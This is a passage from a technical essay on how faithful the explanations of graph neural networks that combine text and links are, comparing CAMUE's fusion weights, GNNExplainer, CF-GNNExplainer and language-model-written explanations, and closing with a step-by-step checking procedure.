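The party data covers 21,015 Twitter users, 6.5 million links and 7 million tweets. Party is known for 586 politicians and 2,976 other users. Ren and colleagues also tested CAMUE on detecting bots, using 3,000 labelled accounts and 27,000 unlabelled ones. They compared strong text vectors from BERT with weak ones from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. "Simple fusion" in the table refers to the GNN design, which feeds the text vectors into R-GCN.

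| Model | Accuracy, party | Accuracy, bots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only, GloVe | 0.688 | 0.565 |
| Text only, BERT | 0.862 | 0.731 |
| Links only | 0.953 | 0.735 |
| Simple fusion, GloVe | 0.840 | 0.683 |
| Simple fusion, BERT | 0.959 | 0.791 |
| Separate encoders with fixed weights, GloVe | 0.952 | 0.734 |
| Separate encoders with fixed weights, BERT | 0.952 | 0.779 |
| CAMUE, GloVe | 0.954 | 0.738 |
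| CAMUE, BERT | 0.961 | 0.782 |

On party prediction, adding weak text vectors by simple fusion lowered accuracy by 11 points compared with links alone, while CAMUE's accuracy did not fall. Nearly all of this advantage came from using separate encoders, which scored 0.952 with fixed weights. Learning weights for each user added only 0.002. With BERT and a plain network in place of R-GCN as the graph encoder, fixed weights did slightly better than learned ones (0.940 against 0.935).

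With strong text vectors, CAMUE and simple fusion perform almost equally well. The test set contains a tenth of the labelled users, so CAMUE's lead of 0.002 on party prediction is less than one person out of about 356, and simple fusion's lead of 0.009 on bots is about three accounts out of 300. Keeping the encoders apart therefore reduced accuracy very little on these tasks. It could lower it more where the neighbours' words matter. If a user posts only about gardening but follows people who post about politics, CAMUE can use the pattern of follows but not what those people write.

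### Whether the weights explain the prediction

Ren and colleagues present the weights as a "contribution map". With BERT, the graph had the larger weight for 73.5% of users in the party data, and for 76.2% of the politicians among them. CAMUE gave more weight to the text for Costello and to the graph for Whitehouse, and in each case that input alone gave the right party. This is encouraging, but it is only two cases, and if either politician was among the 80% of users in the training data, the gate had learned from his label.

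A vector's contribution to the prediction depends on its size as well as its weight. Suppose the final layer is linear, and Costello's graph vector gives a score of −4, towards "Democrat", while his text vector gives +1, towards "Republican". With $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 0$, the graph contributes 0.3 × (−4) = −1.2 and the text contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The total is −0.5, so the model predicts "Democrat" because of the graph, even though the map would show 70% text.

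The constant $\lambda$ also changes the shares. If it is 0.5, the multipliers in this example become 0.8 and 1.2, and the text's share of their total falls from 70% to 60%. With GloVe, the text had zero weight for every user on the map, and Ren and colleagues conclude that CAMUE disregards unreliable text. But any positive $\lambda$ keeps the text in the sum. At 0.5, a user with a graph weight of 1 and a text weight of 0 has multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, so the text still has a quarter of the total.

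The text can also affect the prediction through the gate. Different posts might move Costello's weights from text to graph and so change the predicted party, even if the text vector itself added almost nothing.

Research on other fusion models gives more reason for caution. A gate can find the informative input under ideal conditions. In *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion* (2017), a hidden switch determined which of two artificial inputs was informative, and the learned gate correlated perfectly with the switch. But *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (2019) reports that the weights in an earlier gated network tended to be unstable and did not consistently reflect each input's importance.

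The clearest evidence that attention weights can differ from an input's actual effect comes from *BioSync* (2026), which combines heart, brain, movement and speech data. Its average attention weights all lay between 0.249 and 0.251, although removing the inputs had clearly different effects. The rank correlation between weight and effect averaged only 0.07. In *PQFA* (2026), an image-and-text classifier, the gate gives the image side more weight, but the paper warns against treating this as a measure of how much the model depends on the image, because cross-attention has already mixed the two inputs before they reach the gate. Researchers still read such weights directly as contributions, as *Gated Multimodal Learning for Interpretable Property Energy Performance Prediction* (2026) does for tables, text and spatial data.

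Ren and colleagues offer case studies but no deletion test. *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (2026) reports part of such a test on a sentiment model. When the researchers removed the video, the video gates closed and the audio gates opened. This shows that the gates respond to a missing input, but not that the output depends most on the inputs whose gates are most open.

Comparing CAMUE's weights with two-input Shapley values would show whether the weights explain its predictions. The Shapley values require four scores for each test user: the original score and the scores after replacing $g$ with the average graph vector, $t$ with the average text vector, and both. If the weights explain the predictions, users with a higher $\beta$ should also have a higher text share in the Shapley values, and replacing $t$ should change the prediction more often for users whose text has the larger weight.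 Shuffling the weights among users would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

Analysts should run the check twice, once with the gate's weights frozen and once with the gate recomputing them from the changed inputs. The difference between the two results shows how much the inputs affect the output by changing the gate's weights. If the weights fail the check, the explanation can use the Shapley values instead.

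### Predicting through named concepts

Even if CAMUE's weights passed this check, they would not show which ideas in the text mattered. *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* introduced a different redesign, the Graph Concept Bottleneck. It scores a node and its neighbourhood on about 30 named concepts, such as "Hidden Markov Models", and passes only those scores to the final classifier. Each score is the similarity between the neighbourhood's vector and the concept's vector. A language model generates candidate concepts, and training selects the most useful ones.

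The names could still be misleading, because the scores might carry information about the answer that is unrelated to the concepts. To test this, the researchers replaced the concepts with arbitrary numbers such as "1" and "99". Accuracy was much worse than with real concepts when the set was small but came close when it was large, so the classifier could do well with meaningless names. The numbers failed at every set size when the mix of classes differed between training and test data. The researchers recommend using 30 to 50 concepts.

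The concept scores mix a node's own text with its neighbours' text, so they don't separate the effect of the links from that of the node's own words. The paper compares the scores of a GNN encoder with those of an encoder that receives only the node's own text. For one research paper on evolutionary methods, the text-only encoder also activated "Bayesian Networks", while the GNN encoder concentrated on evolutionary concepts. The difference suggests what the neighbours added, although the two encoders were trained separately and may differ in other ways.

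### Links or neighbours' words

With a finished GNN, it makes sense to find out whether the links or the neighbours' words need explaining before choosing a method. Four runs give a first answer. One keeps everything. Another moves the user's links to random accounts but keeps the number of links. A third keeps the links but gives every neighbour the same average text. The last makes both changes. The user's own posts stay the same throughout. For a made-up user, the scores for "Democrat" might be:

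| | Actual links | Links to random accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual text | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Average text for every neighbour | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The choice of links adds 0.1 to the score with average text and 1.8 with the actual text. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.7, so the prediction depends on what these accounts wrote, and an explanation should name the accounts together with their words. If the score at the bottom left were 1.9, the links would have nearly their full effect without the neighbours' words, and the explanation could leave the words out.

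A single random rewiring might bring in very partisan accounts by chance, so it needs to be repeated. In a two-layer GNN, the average text must also replace the words of accounts two links away.

### Finding a subgraph that keeps the prediction

GNNExplainer is the standard method for finding influential links in a finished GNN. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the most mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

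$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant for a trained model, so the method searches for the subgraph that makes the model's prediction least uncertain.

Taken literally, this objective has a flaw. Suppose a GNN predicts "Democrat" for a user. One subgraph gives "Democrat" a probability of 0.88, which is an entropy of 0.37. Another gives it 0.05, which is an entropy of only 0.20, because the model is now almost certain of "Republican". The formula prefers the second subgraph, although it reverses the prediction. To explain a particular class, Ying and colleagues instead minimise

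$$-\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction and $A$ records the links. This gives 0.13 for the first subgraph and 3.0 for the second.

There are too many subgraphs to try them all, so the method learns a mask $M$ with one number per link. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each number into a strength between 0 and 1. A value of 2 keeps 88% of a link's strength, and −2 keeps 12%. Gradient descent adjusts the mask, with a penalty on its total size, and the method then drops the weak links. The GNN should be run again on the remaining subgraph, because the optimisation used partial links and the final subgraph has whole ones.

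A feature mask $F$ selects entries of the nodes' vectors in a similar way. Setting an entry to zero would miss features for which zero is itself informative, so the method replaces masked entries with values $Z$ drawn from the data:

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F.$$

A feature mask works when each entry in a node's feature vector has a meaning, such as a person's age. With text, each entry is one of the 768 numbers in a BERT vector, and none of these numbers corresponds to a word. The same mask also applies to every node, so it cannot show that one neighbour's posts mattered and another's did not.

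*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the link mask's objective captures whether a subgraph is sufficient but doesn't establish that it is necessary. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) notes that the masks leave it unclear whether a link or feature counts for or against the prediction. For Costello, a high mask value on a like would not show which party the like favoured.

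### Finding the fewest links to remove

Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, search for the smallest set of links whose removal changes the prediction. They multiply the links by a matrix $P$ of zeros and ones and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbf{1}[f(v) = f(\bar{v})]\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \beta\, d(v, \bar{v}).$$

Here $v$ is the node with its original links, $\bar{v}$ is the node after the removals, and $d$ is the number of links removed. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is small when the original class is still probable, so the minus sign pushes the search away from that class. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ sets this term to zero once the prediction has changed. The constant $\beta$, unrelated to CAMUE's text weight, sets the penalty for each removal. The method runs for up to 500 steps and returns the smallest successful change.

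Lucic and colleagues tested CF-GNNExplainer on artificial graphs with planted shapes, where the correct explanation is the shape. By removing an average of 1.5 to 2.4 links, the method changed the prediction for 61% to 93% of nodes, depending on the dataset. At least 94% of the explanations they could check removed only links inside the shape. But these graphs have no text, and the method leaves every node's features unchanged, so it cannot separate the effect of a link from the effect of the neighbour's words.

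*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) tested the explainer on real citation networks. On Cora, it changed the prediction for every paper, and its best explanations removed about two links. But the probability of the original topic fell by an average of only 0.137, which suggests that for many papers the GNN had given that topic only a slightly higher probability than another.

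The explanations also contained unnecessary removals. Villia and colleagues tried every subset of the removed links and measured how often the prediction stayed the same. In a minimal explanation it would always stay the same, because every removal would be needed. On Cora it did so for only 6.6% of subsets, averaged over all the explanations the method produced for a paper, not just the best one. Users of CF-GNNExplainer can therefore restore each removed link in turn to find and drop the unnecessary removals.

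Deletion alone also misses some useful explanations. Costello had liked none of Donald Trump's posts, so removing links can't show whether a few likes would have changed the prediction. *ATEX-CF* (2026) can add links as well as remove them.

Villia and colleagues compared two ways of changing a model's prediction by adding and removing bonds, using data on whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. D4Explainer, which generates altered graphs with a diffusion model, changed the prediction for 90% of the molecules but needed an average of 10.5 edits, in molecules with about 25 bonds. An exhaustive search of up to two removals and two additions succeeded for 65%, with an average of 1.6 edits. For a small graph, it is therefore worth trying all the small changes first, although many of the edited molecules may be chemically implausible. If the model also takes a written description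 of the molecule, each edit can make that description wrong, so the text needs checking as well.

Each graph in Villia and colleagues' Twitter data represents a single tweet, with words as nodes. The results therefore show little about explaining links between users, although the data might look closer to party prediction.

### Explanations written by a language model

A list of links or nodes is hard to read when every node has a paragraph of text. *GraphXAIN* (2024) gives a language model the subgraph and feature importances from an existing explainer and has it write a narrative. The narrative can't be more faithful than the explainer's output, and the language model may add reasons that aren't in that output.

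*GraphNarrator* first uses a saliency method to score every node and word for its importance to the prediction. It then arranges the neighbourhood as a document, with the target node first, its neighbours as sections and subsections, and a score after each word. GPT-4o mini writes candidate explanations from this document. The system keeps those that are short, make the GNN's answer easy to predict, and help another language model fill in the important words when they are hidden. It fine-tunes GPT-4o mini on these explanations and repeats the process. Finally, it trains a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write explanations from only the original text and the GNN's prediction.

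This last step makes the system easy to use but weakens the connection to the GNN. The finished writer receives neither the saliency scores nor anything from inside the GNN. If two GNNs made the same prediction for different reasons, the writer would receive the same input for both.

The main test does not detect this problem. It measures simulatability, here how often the GNN's prediction can be inferred from the explanation. GraphNarrator scored 0.97 on Cora, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4o without special training, but a version without the saliency scores also reached 0.97. As with the reasons Park's model wrote, the text can reveal the answer. Removing the saliency scores slightly lowered the measure of how well explanations captured the important words, from 0.418 to 0.402, but that measure relies on the saliency method to identify those words.

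*From Nodes to Narratives* criticises explanations that use only inputs and outputs, for the same reason. Its method, GSPELL, converts the GNN's vector for each node into a few tokens that a language model can process. The prompt includes these tokens and the predicted class. The language model then writes a sentence about each neighbour and labels that neighbour as supporting the prediction or not. The supporting nodes form the explanation.

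The researchers measured how often the GNN's prediction stayed the same when they kept only the nodes in the explanation. They used Cora, a network of Wikipedia articles called WikiCS, and LIAR, a fact-checking dataset:

| Nodes kept | Cora: same prediction (%) | Cora: nodes | WikiCS: same prediction (%) | WikiCS: nodes | LIAR: same prediction (%) | LIAR: nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
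| GNNExplainer | 96.5 | 17.9 | 99.0 | 1,930.9 | 100 | 474.0 |
| Random half of the neighbourhood | 93.7 | 18.7 | 93.3 | 994.8 | 100 | 469.4 |
| Language-model baseline | 94.5 | 3.3 | 91.4 | 21.2 | 100 | 2.2 |
| GSPELL | 86.5 | 2.1 | 86.5 | 12.8 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Target node alone | 77.5 | 1.0 | 72.3 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |

GSPELL's explanations are much shorter than GNNExplainer's, but on Cora the language-model baseline preserved 8 points more of the predictions than GSPELL did, with about one extra node. The random selections also scored well, so a high score is weak evidence of a good explanation when the explanation is large. On LIAR, the target node alone was enough for every prediction by the misinformation model, so any other nodes in an explanation were unnecessary, including the hundreds that GNNExplainer cited.

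Removing nodes gave a less favourable result. On Cora, accuracy fell by 5.8 points without the supporting neighbours, compared with 1.2 points without the same number of random ones. But it fell by 7.8 points without the neighbours that GSPELL had labelled as not supporting the prediction. WikiCS showed the same pattern, with falls of 4.2 points for supporting and 4.7 for non-supporting neighbours. This may be because the non-supporting groups were larger, but the labels clearly need checking. On Amazon products, removing supporting neighbours had the larger effect, as expected, with a fall of 8.2 points compared with 3.0 for non-supporting ones.

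One of the paper's examples shows how a fluent explanation can mislead. The prompt represents each neighbouring product only by tokens made from its GNN vector. Yet the language model guesses that one product is a yoga mat or resistance band, citing "its mention of" words such as "workout". A reader would think these words were quoted from the product description, but the model may have inferred them from the vector or made them up. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations may not reflect the true causes of a prediction.

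Asking a graph-language model to explain its own predictions doesn't avoid the problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that such explanations can also be "coherent but misleading". A simple way to check any written explanation is to give the model that writes it a false prediction. If the prompt says the GNN predicted "Republican" for Costello, and the model produces an equally confident account from the same likes and posts, its explanations follow the label and are poor evidence of how the GNN works.

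### A procedure for graph-plus-text models

1. **Test each input alone.** Run the model with all the links removed, then with all the text replaced by an average, then with both changes. If changing one input hardly affects the score in any of these runs, the explanation should state this and should not cite details from that input.
2. **Separate link effects from neighbour-text effects.** Use the four runs with actual and random links and with actual and average text. If the interaction is large, explain the links and words together. A model with separate encoders for links and text, such as CAMUE, doesn't need this step.
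3. **Pick a method that fits the result.** For separate encoders, report each input's measured contribution. For a finished GNN, use CF-GNNExplainer to find links whose removal would change the prediction, or GNNExplainer to find a subgraph that preserves it. If the neighbours' words matter, also remove words or whole posts while keeping the links. Use a language model only to put these findings into sentences, and check each sentence against them.
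4. **Run a deletion test.** Apply the removal and keep-only tests to the links and words that the explanation cites, with random links and words from the same neighbourhood for comparison. If the cited parts do no better than random ones, discard the explanation, however convincing it is.
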